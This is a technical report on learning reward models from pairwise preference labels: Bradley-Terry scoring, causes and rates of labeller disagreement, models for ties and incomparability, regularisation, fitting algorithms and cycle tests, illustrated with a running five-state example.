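# Abstaining Under Uncertain Pairwise Preference Labels in Reward Learning

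## Pairwise labels, learned scores and kinds of abstention

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that estimates a goal from people's judgments, rather than taking it from an engineer as a formula. Usually, a person compares two examples of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A statistical model called the reward model uses many such choices to give each example a score, and a training procedure then changes the system so that its behaviour scores higher. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, in this way. Researchers had earlier used the same steps to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

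People who compare the same two examples do not always agree on which is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reported about 73% agreement among its labellers. A reward model nevertheless gives every example a single score, whether the labels behind it were unanimous, evenly split or absent. Abstention means withholding an answer when the evidence for it is too scarce or too divided. In reward learning, the withheld answer may be the ranking of two examples or, more drastically, the score of a single example.

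### From labels to scores

In this report, a *state* is anything to which the reward model assigns a real number, called its *score*. A *pairwise preference label* records which of two states a labeller chose.

In robotics the state is usually a short stretch of behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and asked in which clip better things happened. A robot clip covers 15 to 60 time steps. The reward model gives each step a reward and the clip's score is the sum of these rewards, so a label applies to the sum rather than to any single step. When the team tried single frames, it found that matching the results from clips would take many more comparisons. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes this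 format, with segments of fixed length and a label for the first segment, the second, or an equal preference.

For language models, the state is a prompt together with one response, and the reward model gives it a single score. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. The trainers then split each ranking into all its pairs, so four responses produced 6 labels and nine produced 36.

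The *choice probability* for a pair of states is the probability that a labeller drawn from the labelling process picks the first state. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines it from the distribution of labels alone, as the share of labels for the two states in which the first one wins. The *Bradley-Terry model* is a further assumption that introduces scores. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952.

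The model gives each state a positive strength. The probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The score is the logarithm of the strength, which can be any real number, and the formula becomes

P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = σ(s(A) − s(B)), with σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

Here σ is the logistic function, and the difference s(A) − s(B) is the *margin*. A margin of 0 means a choice probability of 50%, a margin of 1 about 73%, and a margin of 3 about 95%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Trainers fix the constant by convention. Christiano and colleagues centred the rewards on zero, and the InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that responses its labellers wrote averaged zero.

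To find the scores, trainers minimise the logistic loss, also known as cross-entropy. Each label adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = − Σ log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)).

Suppose the first state of a pair won w of n comparisons. The slope of the pair's loss with respect to the margin m is n·σ(m) − w, which is zero when the predicted probability σ(m) equals the observed frequency w/n. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the two states' scores apart without limit only if one state won every comparison.

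### A running example

Take five states, A to E, and 74 labels.

| Pair | Labels | Observed frequency | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 12 of 22 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| B over C | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| A over C | 24 of 29 | 0.83 | 1.57 |
| D over C | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | no finite value |
| E over any other | none | none | undetermined |

The scores ln 24 for A, ln 20 for B and ln 5 for C (about 3.18, 3.00 and 1.61) fit the labels among these states exactly. The strengths are then 24, 20 and 5, and the formula gives 24/44 = 12/22 for A over B, 20/25 = 16/20 for B over C, and 24/29 for A over C. An exact fit is rare because the margin of A over C must equal the sum of the margins of A over B and B over C, and real frequencies rarely meet that condition.

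Removing a small margin also changes the loss very little. Giving A and B equal scores would raise the loss on their 22 labels from 15.16 to 15.25, whereas doing the same for B and C would raise the loss on their 20 labels from 10.01 to 13.86.

D and E have no such solution. D won all its comparisons, so the slope 3·σ(m) − 3 is negative at every finite margin and the fitted score grows without bound. The loss doesn't depend on E's score, so every value fits equally well. Fang and colleagues state the general requirement using the *comparison graph*, whose nodes are the states and whose edges are the labelled pairs. To rank all the states, they require a chain of comparisons linking each state to every other, which E lacks because it has no edges.

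The learned scores then take the place of the labellers' judgments. Christiano and colleagues used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust a policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions) to maximize predicted reward. Contractors kept comparing new clips during this training. In InstructGPT, the policy is the language model. It produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO raises the probability of high-scoring responses. The objective subtracts a penalty, β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of the response y under the new model and the starting model. The penalty keeps the new model close to the starting model. A simpler use of the scores is best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

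Suppose that A and B are two responses to the same prompt and that labellers preferred A by 12 to 10. Best-of-N would then choose A over B whenever it sampled both. If the PPO objective contains only the score and the penalty, maximising it exactly multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(margin/β). At an illustrative β of 0.1, that factor is about 6, so a nearly even split among labellers becomes a marked preference in the trained system.

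### Label randomness and estimation uncertainty

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. More information reduces only epistemic uncertainty. For preferences, the corresponding kinds are *label randomness*, the variation in a pair's labels that remains however many a trainer collects, and *estimation uncertainty*, the uncertainty about the scores that more labels would reduce.

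A against B is mostly a case of label randomness. It is a *near-chance pair*, meaning that its choice probability is close to one half. If that probability is 12/22, another 2,200 labels will split about 1,200 to 1,000. There is also some estimation uncertainty, because the standard error with 22 labels is about 11 percentage points, too large to tell whether the majority prefers A or B. More labels would resolve that, but the labellers would still disagree.

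*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), which concerns language models acting as judges, measures the randomness by the entropy of the annotators' choices. At the observed frequencies, this entropy is 0.99 bits out of a possible 1 for A against B, and 0.72 bits for B against C. The paper also counts a correct prediction of a split among annotators as zero error. A reward model that gives A a 55% chance of being preferred to B may therefore have very little left to learn about the pair.

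The difficulty with E is the opposite. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally plausible. The averaged prediction is one half for both, so it does not distinguish them. Likewise, a learner that knows nothing about E will put E's chance of being preferred to A at one half. This is close to the figure for A against B, but a few dozen labels could completely change the estimate for E.

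D won all three of its comparisons with C, but three labels are too few to settle which is better. If labellers chose between them by tossing a coin, D would still win all three one time in eight. Fitting the data pushes D's score up without limit, even though this pair has the least evidence of any labelled pair in the table.

A neural network will still output a finite score for D and for E. It computes scores from features that the states share, which is how a reward model handles prompts and responses that nobody has compared, as Fang and colleagues note. The score for E is based entirely on E's resemblance to other states.

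*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, states that the Bradley-Terry model assumes each state has one fixed true score and all the randomness comes from drawing the label. Under this assumption, any uncertainty about a score is estimation uncertainty. Some researchers instead add Gaussian noise to the score, with a variance that differs from state to state. This flattens the logistic curve, so every choice probability approaches one half as the noise grows.

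The boundary also depends on what the data record. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature to the description of a case can make outcomes that seemed random predictable. If the 22 labels on A and B included the labellers' names, part of the split might be explained by stable differences between people. So label randomness is always relative to a particular labelling process and description of the states.

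Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the source of a system's uncertainty matters when the system can refuse or delay a decision, or can act to reduce its uncertainty first. The source may not matter if the system has to answer at once.

### Four acts called abstention

In reward learning, abstention can mean that a labeller skips a pair, a trainer drops it from the data, a model outputs no ranking for it, or a model outputs no score for a state. A language model answering "I don't know" is different, because that answer is a response and receives a score like any other.

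Labellers can skip a pair only if the interface lets them. Christiano and colleagues offered a "tie" button for clips that looked about the same and a "can't tell" button for clips the contractor could not follow. They told contractors on a pendulum task to expect many ties when the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" when it was off screen. The InstructGPT team asked its labellers to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. A tie is not an abstention, because it enters the loss as half a win for each side and pulls the margin towards zero, whereas a skipped pair adds nothing. Ten ties between A and B would lower A's observed frequency from 0.545 to 0.531, while ten "can't tells" would not change it.

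After labelling, trainers can discard pairs from the data. Christiano and colleagues left out every "can't tell" pair, but a trainer can also drop pairs that labellers did answer, for instance because the answers split. Dropping a pair does not make the reward model abstain on it. If a trainer deletes all 22 labels comparing A with B, the labels comparing each with C still give A a score of ln 24 and B a score of ln 20, up to a shared constant, so the model still scores A above B by 0.18.

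A system declines to order a pair after the reward model has been fitted. *RewardUQ* gives each score a confidence interval and calls a pair "unconfident" if the two intervals overlap. If all intervals have equal width, those of A and B overlap once they extend more than 0.09 on either side of each score, while those of B and C overlap only beyond 0.69. *RewardUQ* uses this test to grade reward models. A deployed system could use it to withhold an order, and whether it should depends on how much worse a wrong order is than no order. Withholding the order of A and B doesn't change either score, so both states can still rank above C.

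Declining to score a state leaves more pairs unordered than declining to order a single pair. Five states form ten pairs, of which nine remain without an order for A and B, but only six remain without a score for E. Policy training also needs a reward for each state the policy produces, so the trainer has to discard an unscored sample or substitute another value. *RewardUQ* cites several methods that filter out uncertain rewards during policy training, and others that penalise them. A near-chance pair is weak grounds for declining to score either state. Labellers split almost evenly between A and B, but A beat C in 24 of 29 comparisons and B beat C in 16 of 20, so the labels place both well above C. There are stronger grounds for not scoring E, because no label places it relative to any other state.

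## What a split or inconsistent label can mean

In the running example, labellers preferred A to B by 12 to 10. Several different causes, separately or in combination, can produce this split, so we can't tell from the count alone which ones did.

### Six sources of a split

*Indifference* means that a labeller finds two states equally good, such as two responses that give the same correct answer in different words. *Incomparability* means that the labeller finds neither state better but doesn't find them equal. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) uses the conflict between speed and safety in self-driving cars as an example of incomparability. A small improvement distinguishes the two situations. Correcting a typo in one of two equally good responses should make the labeller prefer it, but taking a second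 off the faster car's journey won't settle a choice between speed and safety.

A *slip* is a choice that goes against the labeller's own preference. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman et al., 2023) describes a labeller who occasionally mixes up two options of similar value. *Inattention* means choosing without comparing the states, for instance by always clicking the left one.

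*Missing context* means that the labellers lack information the comparison depends on and fill the gap in different ways. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that told a language model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described the server's strengths, while the other played the part and displayed a command line, and the prompt allows both readings.

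In *stable disagreement*, people have settled preferences that differ. Zhang and colleagues cite a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and people differ in how much detail they like.

| Source | Would more labels resolve it? | Would better instructions? | Would a third answer option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | No | No | Yes, "equal" |
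| Incomparability | No | Only by ranking the criteria | Yes, "can't compare" |
| Slips | Yes, if they are a minority | A little | No |
| Inattention | Only labels from other people | Rarely; attention checks help more | No |
| Missing context | No | Yes | Partly, "can't tell" |
| Stable disagreement | No, they only measure the split | Only by imposing one standard | No |

A labeller's slips, where they pick the worse option, can show how close two options are. Barnett and colleagues model the choice probability as σ(k·m), where m is the margin between the options and k is the labeller's reliability, so slips become more common as the margin shrinks. If a labeller always picks A over B, we learn that A is better but not by how much, and if they sometimes pick B, we learn that the margin is small. Christiano and colleagues assumed a different kind of slip, a 10% chance that the labeller answers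 at random however large the margin. Slips of this kind carry no information about the margin, and the assumption caps the predicted choice probability at 95%.

Researchers can remove incomparability by settling the trade-off in their instructions. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge a hopping robot first by how far its centre moved to the right, and to consider its height only if the two clips were roughly tied. The resulting labels are easier to fit, but they reflect the researchers' view of the trade-off rather than the contractors'.

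Zhang and colleagues looked for common sources of disagreement by reading samples of pairs that labellers disagreed on and noting the likely causes, often several for one pair. Differences in length played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, underspecified prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than labelling mistakes. This goes somewhat beyond what their method can show, because finding that two responses differ in length doesn't establish that a particular labeller consistently prefers the shorter one. That would require questioning the same labeller repeatedly.

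### How often labellers agree

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Agreement rates in later studies vary widely, partly because the studies treat ties differently. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. Zhang and colleagues analysed all four labels, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the experts with the crowdworkers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues converted the score differences into preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected direct comparisons of HelpSteer2 responses, with six degrees of preference and no "equal" option.

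Two other studies did allow ties. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with annotators from the general public. In the table, κ is weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Labels | Measured agreement |
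|---|---|
| MultiPref, four labellers per pair (Zhang and colleagues) | 39% of pairs diverge; κ = 0.268 |
| MultiPref, two experts per pair (Jha) | Different labels on 50.1% of pairs |
| HelpSteer2 (Zhang and colleagues) | 24% of pairs diverge; κ = 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | κ = 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after |
| Research ideas (*Distill, Debate, Discover*) | Same label on 44.0%, opposite winners on 10.0% |
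| In-house and public groups, 209 pairs (*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*) | Same label on 70%, opposite winners on 4.5% |

In the last two rows, most of the disagreement is between a tie and a preference. People gave different labels for 56% of the comparisons of research ideas, but named opposite winners for only 10%. The 39% for MultiPref reflects more serious disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging only if the labellers disagree about the winner and at least one of them expresses more than a slight preference.

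The κ of 0.878 is weak evidence of how far people agree, because selecting labels for their agreement necessarily raises κ. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair, discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart, and then discarded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. The 0.489 better reflects what the labellers did.

Jha compared experts with crowdworkers on the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. These differences seem to reflect stable disagreement between the groups, but with only two labels per group, some could be due to chance. If all four people picked a winner at random, both groups would be unanimous on a quarter of pairs and would name opposite winners on half of those. However,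 random picks should be rarer when one response comes from a much stronger model, and Jha found that the groups diverged about equally often (48% to 51%) whether the models were closely matched or far apart.

Asking the same person twice gives more direct evidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, and preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when their first answer was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better", but with so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

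If each labeller had a favourite in every pair and picked it 80% of the time, they would give the same answer twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with the same favourites would also agree only 68% of the time. Disagreement between people is therefore poor evidence that their tastes differ, unless the same study also measures how often each person disagrees with themselves.

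*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports much steadier judgments. Its annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reversed order. Each repeat rating was within one point of the original. This is a lenient test, because on a five-point preference scale one point separates "slightly better" from "about the same". Annotators agreed with each other more about form (a correlation of 0.69) than about meaning (0.45).

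Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some inconsistent labels reflect no preference. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again months later. Other people weigh real considerations but form their preference on the spot, so it changes with the context. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a labeller who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning, but they worry that wording or presentation order could produce the same 75%. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, which would not happen if inconsistent answers cancelled out. Collecting more labels therefore does not correct for inattention that biases answers in one direction.

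*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that labels shift with the labeller's state. Checking this would require records of who labelled what and when. Datasets often include timestamps but lack detailed logs of how tasks reached the labellers.

Language models that act as labellers are also inconsistent. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol kept at least 89.0% of its decisions on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness when the order of the two research ideas was reversed. Claude Opus 4.8 kept at least 80.3% on those criteria, but only 72% to 76% on significance and clarity. Jha's three smaller judges switched to the opposite winner on 24% to 45% of pairs.

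### Answer options and models for them

Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each clip and left out the "can't tell" pairs, which their paper calls incomparable. Their instructions for the Atari games asked contractors to avoid the "can't tell" button unless they were truly confused. The discarded answers were therefore mostly cases of missing context, and contractors had no button to report being torn between two goals.

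Other interfaces combine the categories differently. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offers "A", "B", "tie" and "both bad / cannot judge". The last answer can mean that both responses are wrong, and possibly equally bad, or that nobody could judge the pair reliably.

Two classical models extend Bradley-Terry to ties. Rao and Kupper proposed theirs in 1967. It adds a threshold η ≥ 0 that the difference between two states has to overcome before a labeller names a winner. For a margin m = s(A) − s(B),

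P(A over B) = σ(m − η), P(B over A) = σ(−m − η),

and the remaining probability belongs to a tie. Davidson's model of 1970 gives the tie its own weight ν instead:

P(A over B) = exp(m/2)/D, P(B over A) = exp(−m/2)/D, P(tie) = ν/D,

where D = exp(m/2) + exp(−m/2) + ν. In both models ties are most likely at m = 0. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found this pattern on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Ties were more common between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21.1% among the closest.

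The same ties affect the estimated margin differently in each model. Suppose labellers add ten ties to the 12–10 record for A and B. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the margin from 0.18 to 0.13. The Rao-Kupper model, fitted to this pair alone, gives 0.14 with η = 0.65. Davidson's model leaves the margin at 0.18 with ν = 0.91, because in that model the ratio of wins to losses is always exp(m). With these parameters, a pair with a margin of 3 would be tied 16% of the time under Davidson's model and 6% under the Rao-Kupper model.

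Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, cover finer answers such as "slightly better". They turn each answer into a number Z between 0 and 1, for example 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and minimise

−Z·log σ(m) − (1 − Z)·log σ(−m).

Liu and colleagues assume only that the average of Z for a pair equals its choice probability. If that probability is 0.8, labellers could answer "better" 60% of the time and "equal" 40% of the time, or "better" 80% of the time and "worse" 20% of the time. Both records have the same average, so they lead to the same margin. They prove that, under this assumption, changing the scale does not change the expected loss. Moving from binary labels to finer ones also lowers or leaves unchanged a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise.

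The assumption depends on labellers using the words in the right proportions. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest defining "slightly better" in the instructions as "75% of the population would prefer this response". That gives the number a clear meaning, but labellers must then predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own.

None of these models represents incomparability. They treat a tie as evidence that two scores are close, which is wrong for a fast car and a safe car that differ greatly in both respects. Drago and colleagues replace the single score with several utilities, one for each objective. For a given pair, let S be the sum of the differences in utility across the objectives, and let C be the spread of those differences, meaning the square root of the sum of their squared deviations from their mean. The four possible answers receive these weights:

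- first state better: exp(S/2)
- second state better: exp(−S/2)
- equal: exp(a)
- incomparable: exp(g·C + b)

The probability of an answer is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights. The parameters a and b set how readily the labeller answers "equal" and "incomparable", and g sets the sensitivity to conflict.

In an example with two objectives, let a = 0.5, b = 0 and g = 1. If one car is 3 units better on speed and 3 units worse on safety, then S = 0 and C = 4.24, and the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 95%. If the cars are identical on both objectives, S and C are both 0, and "equal" is the most likely answer at 35%. A Bradley-Terry model with summed utility as its score would predict an even split in both cases. With one objective and no "incomparable" answers, the model reduces to Davidson's model.

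Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss, so training can get stuck at a suboptimal solution. They also assume that "incomparable" signals a real conflict between objectives. If labellers also choose it when they are confused, the model will be fitted to conflicts that do not exist, so the labelling interface needs a separate "can't tell" option.

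### Labellers who answer "equal" to save effort

People can also click "equal" to get past a difficult comparison quickly. Suppose 30% of the answers on B and C come from people who click "equal" without looking, and the rest prefer B by 80 to 20. The recorded answers are then 56% for B, 14% for C and 30% ties. The margin among people who did compare B and C is 1.39, but counting ties as half-wins gives 0.90, and the Rao-Kupper model gives 1.03. The average label falls from 0.80 to 0.71, which violates the assumption of Liu and colleagues.

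Davidson's model recovers 1.39 when fitted to this pair alone, but in practice a trainer fits one ν to all pairs. Genuine ties become rarer as the margin grows, while careless ties do not. No single ν fits both kinds, so the model underestimates the margins of clear pairs.

Wang and colleagues left out the "equal" option to keep people from avoiding a choice and to make them examine small differences more closely. They did not measure whether this worked. If the careless 30% click at random instead, B still wins 71% of the time and the fitted margin is again 0.90, but the carelessness no longer shows up as ties. Some of it may appear as a position effect. The second response won in 41.6% of their comparisons and the first in 36.5%, with most of that gap among "slightly better" answers, where people might otherwise have said "equal". Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may also have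 produced more of the second responses.

The usual quality checks miss a labeller who always answers "equal". This labeller is consistent on repeated pairs, even in reversed order, and passes catch items made of two identical responses, such as those in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Detecting this labeller requires pairs with an obvious winner, such as a correct answer and a blank one.

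## The scores a model learns from inconsistent labels

The logistic loss depends only on how often each state in a pair won, so a 12–10 split affects the scores the same way whether it came from indifference, carelessness or a difference in taste.

### How records combine

For a single pair, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the observed frequency. When a state appears in several pairs, the same score is used in all of them, and the best fit meets a weaker condition. Fang and colleagues show that each state's predicted wins, summed over all its comparisons, must equal its actual wins. In the running example, A won 12 comparisons against B and 24 against C, so the fitted scores must predict 36 wins for A in total, but not necessarily that split.

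Suppose labellers had split 10–10 on B against C, instead of preferring B by 16 to 4. The comparisons with C would then imply that A leads B by 1.57, while the direct comparisons imply a lead of only 0.18. Fitting all the labels gives a lead of 0.62. The model predicts 14.3 wins for A over B and 21.7 over C, a total of 36.

Labels that split almost evenly between two responses pull their scores together, and do so more strongly as the number of labels grows. If a trainer deleted the 22 labels on A and B because they looked uninformative, the margin would rise from 0.62 to 1.57.

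### Unanimous records and Ford's condition

Unanimous labels, such as D's three wins over C, push two scores apart without limit. Ford proved in 1957 exactly when finite scores exist. His condition, as stated in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021), is that however we divide the states into two groups, each group contains a state that has beaten a state in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) expresses the same condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. Finite scores exist, and are unique up to a shared constant, if and only if we can get from any state to any other by following the arrows.

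A, B and C meet the condition because each has beaten the other two at least once. Adding D breaks it, because D has beaten C but no state has beaten D, so no arrow leads to D. One win for C over D would restore it. D would then have won 3 of its 4 comparisons with C, so its margin over C would be ln 3, or 1.10, and its score would be 2.71. That single label would move D from infinitely far above every other state to third place, behind A (3.18) and B (3.00).

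A group of states can also fail the condition. If A and B had won every comparison with C, their scores would rise infinitely far above C's, while the margin between A and B would stay at 0.18.

When the condition fails, some fitted probabilities are 0 or 1, as *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* points out. In the example, the model would predict with certainty that D beats C, and also that D beats A and B, although nobody has compared D with A or B. The margins among A, B and C would not change.

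*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how much harm a single label can do. In its example, the true scores of three options are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third option has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, its fitted score is infinitely higher than the first option's, and a system that maximises the score will choose it.

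Zhu and colleagues call this the root cause of two known problems: reward models can get worse at predicting new labels after one pass through the training data, and policies trained hard on a learned reward can perform worse on the true reward. Their proof assumes that every option has its own score. A neural network computes scores from shared features, so a label cannot change one score independently of the others. The proof therefore does not show how much of the problem in large reward models has this cause.

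### What regularisation decides

Trainers can keep the scores finite by *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for extreme scores to the loss. A common form, the ridge penalty, adds (λ/2)·m² to the loss for a single pair with margin m, where the trainer chooses λ. The table gives the margins from fitting each pair on its own.

| Record | No penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
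| A over B, 12 of 22 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| B over C, 16 of 20 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.08 |
| D over C, 3 of 3 | infinite | 4.24 | 2.43 | 0.88 |

The penalty hardly changes the margin learned from the near-even record, but it almost entirely determines D's margin. D's lead over C is larger than B's at λ = 0.1 and smaller at λ = 1. The labels are the same in both cases, so whether D ranks above or below B depends on the trainer's choice of λ.

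Another method is to add invented comparisons to the data. Fang and colleagues note that one family of Bayesian priors has exactly this effect. Giving each side one extra win changes D's record to 4 of 5 and its margin to 1.39, which ties D with B. Giving each side half a win changes D's record to 3.5 of 4 and its margin to 1.95, which puts D above A.

No label affects E's score, so regularisation alone determines it. A ridge penalty on all five scores sets E's score to exactly their average. That score is easy to mistake for evidence that E is of average quality.

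As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose replacing the labels after each pass through the data with softer ones based on the model's own predictions. The model still learns the choice probabilities of pairs that labellers compared often, but it largely ignores pairs that they rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues report better reward models both in simulations with a separate score for each state and with neural networks. However, a rarely compared state still receives a score, with no indication of how little evidence supports it.

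### Algorithms for finding the scores

Zermelo's 1929 paper also gave a way to compute the scores. Let πᵢ be the strength of state i, wᵢⱼ the number of times i beat j, and nᵢⱼ the number of times labellers compared them. The algorithm starts from any positive strengths and repeatedly applies

πᵢ ← (total wins of i) / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)].

If A, B and C all start with a score of 1, the first round gives 1.41, 1.24 and 0.37. Over later rounds, the scores approach the ratio 24 : 20 : 5.

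For D, the formula reduces to adding C's strength to D's in every round, so D's strength never converges. If C's strength stays at 1 and D's starts at 1, the margin is 4.6 after 100 rounds and 9.2 after 10,000. Stopping early gives D a finite score, but the score depends on the number of rounds.

Zermelo's algorithm can be slow, and Newman proposed a family of variants in 2023:

πᵢ ← Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ(απᵢ + πⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ)] / Σⱼ [(αwᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ)].

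Setting α = 1 gives Zermelo's algorithm, while α = 0 is usually fastest in practice. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) establishes when these variants converge and how quickly. The analysis assumes Ford's condition and covers the last stage of the computation, when the strengths are already close to the solution.

The result depends on the order of the updates. If the algorithm updates one strength at a time and uses each new value immediately, the error shrinks for every α ≥ 0. Newman had already proved that this version converges from any starting point. If the algorithm instead updates all the strengths simultaneously, it is certain to converge for α ≥ 1 but can fail to for smaller values. With α = 0, it can fail when the labels depart severely from the Bradley-Terry model, or when the states form two groups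 and labellers compare only across them, for example when every comparison pairs a human-written response with a machine-written one.

If a fit does not converge, either finite scores do not exist or the update rule is unsuitable, and we can check Ford's condition to find out which. Convergence shows only that the algorithm has found the best-fitting scores, which may still describe the labels badly.

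### The cycle criterion

The *odds* of A over B are the probability that A wins divided by the probability that B wins, and the *log odds* are the logarithm of the odds. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores exist exactly when, for every labelled pair, the log odds equal the difference between the two states' scores.

If scores fit the choice probabilities exactly, the log odds must sum to zero around any cycle of labelled pairs, because the score differences cancel on returning to the starting state. The converse also holds when all choice probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. We can give one state a score of 0 and find the others by adding log odds along a chain of labelled pairs. If the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, all chains to a state give the same score.

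The running example passes the test, since 0.18 + 1.39 − 1.57 = 0.

Three new states, X, Y and Z, form a preference cycle if labellers prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each 70% of the time. The log odds of each step are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and they sum to 2.54 rather than zero, so no scores can reproduce these probabilities.

If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, each state wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, so it wins half overall. Equal scores predict that total for every state, and under Ford's condition no other scores do. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, an error of 20 percentage points each time. More labels would shrink any confidence interval around the scores towards zero, but the error would stay at 20 points.

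The margin can thus be zero even when a clear majority of labels favour one state. The model's output for X and Y is the same as for two states between which labellers are indifferent. A trainer can tell the two cases apart only by comparing the prediction with the observed label frequency for that pair.

The criterion can fail even when the majority preferences form a consistent ranking. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and A to C 90% of the time. The first two log odds sum to 0.81, but the third is 2.20. If each pair has the same number of labels, the fitted scores rank the states correctly but predict preference rates of 68%, 68% and 82%.

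Many datasets cannot reveal such failures. According to Fang and colleagues, HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between chatbot responses, has about 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses. Each response therefore appears in only one comparison, so the comparison graph has no cycles to test. If every response had its own score, the scores could fit any choice probabilities. But a neural network uses the same features to fit related comparisons, so contradictions between those comparisons can distort the scores without showing up as a cycle.

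### The closest Bradley-Terry model

When no scores fit exactly, training finds a compromise, and Pukdee and colleagues prove which one. They measure the mismatch for a pair by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between its choice probability p and the model's prediction r:

KL(p, r) = p·ln(p/r) + (1 − p)·ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)].

The divergence is zero when the prediction is right and positive otherwise. With unlimited labels, the average loss per label is

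average loss = constant + Σ (share of comparisons spent on the pair) × KL(p, r),

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. The constant comes from label randomness, and no choice of scores can reduce it. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, with more weight on the pairs that labellers compare more often. If scores that fit exactly exist, and the network can represent them, training finds them.

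For the 70% cycle, the constant is 0.611 and the divergence is 0.082, so the loss is 0.693. The divergence is not symmetric around the true value. When the true value is 70%, predicting 90% gives a divergence of 0.154, nearly twice that of predicting 50%, although both predictions are wrong by 20 points.

The weights matter whenever the fit is imperfect. Suppose labellers compare X with Y ten times as often as they compare either of the other pairs, and their preferences do not change.

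| Pair | Labellers' preference | Prediction, equal counts | Prediction, X–Y ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 70% | 50% | 67% |
| Y over Z | 70% | 50% | 41% |
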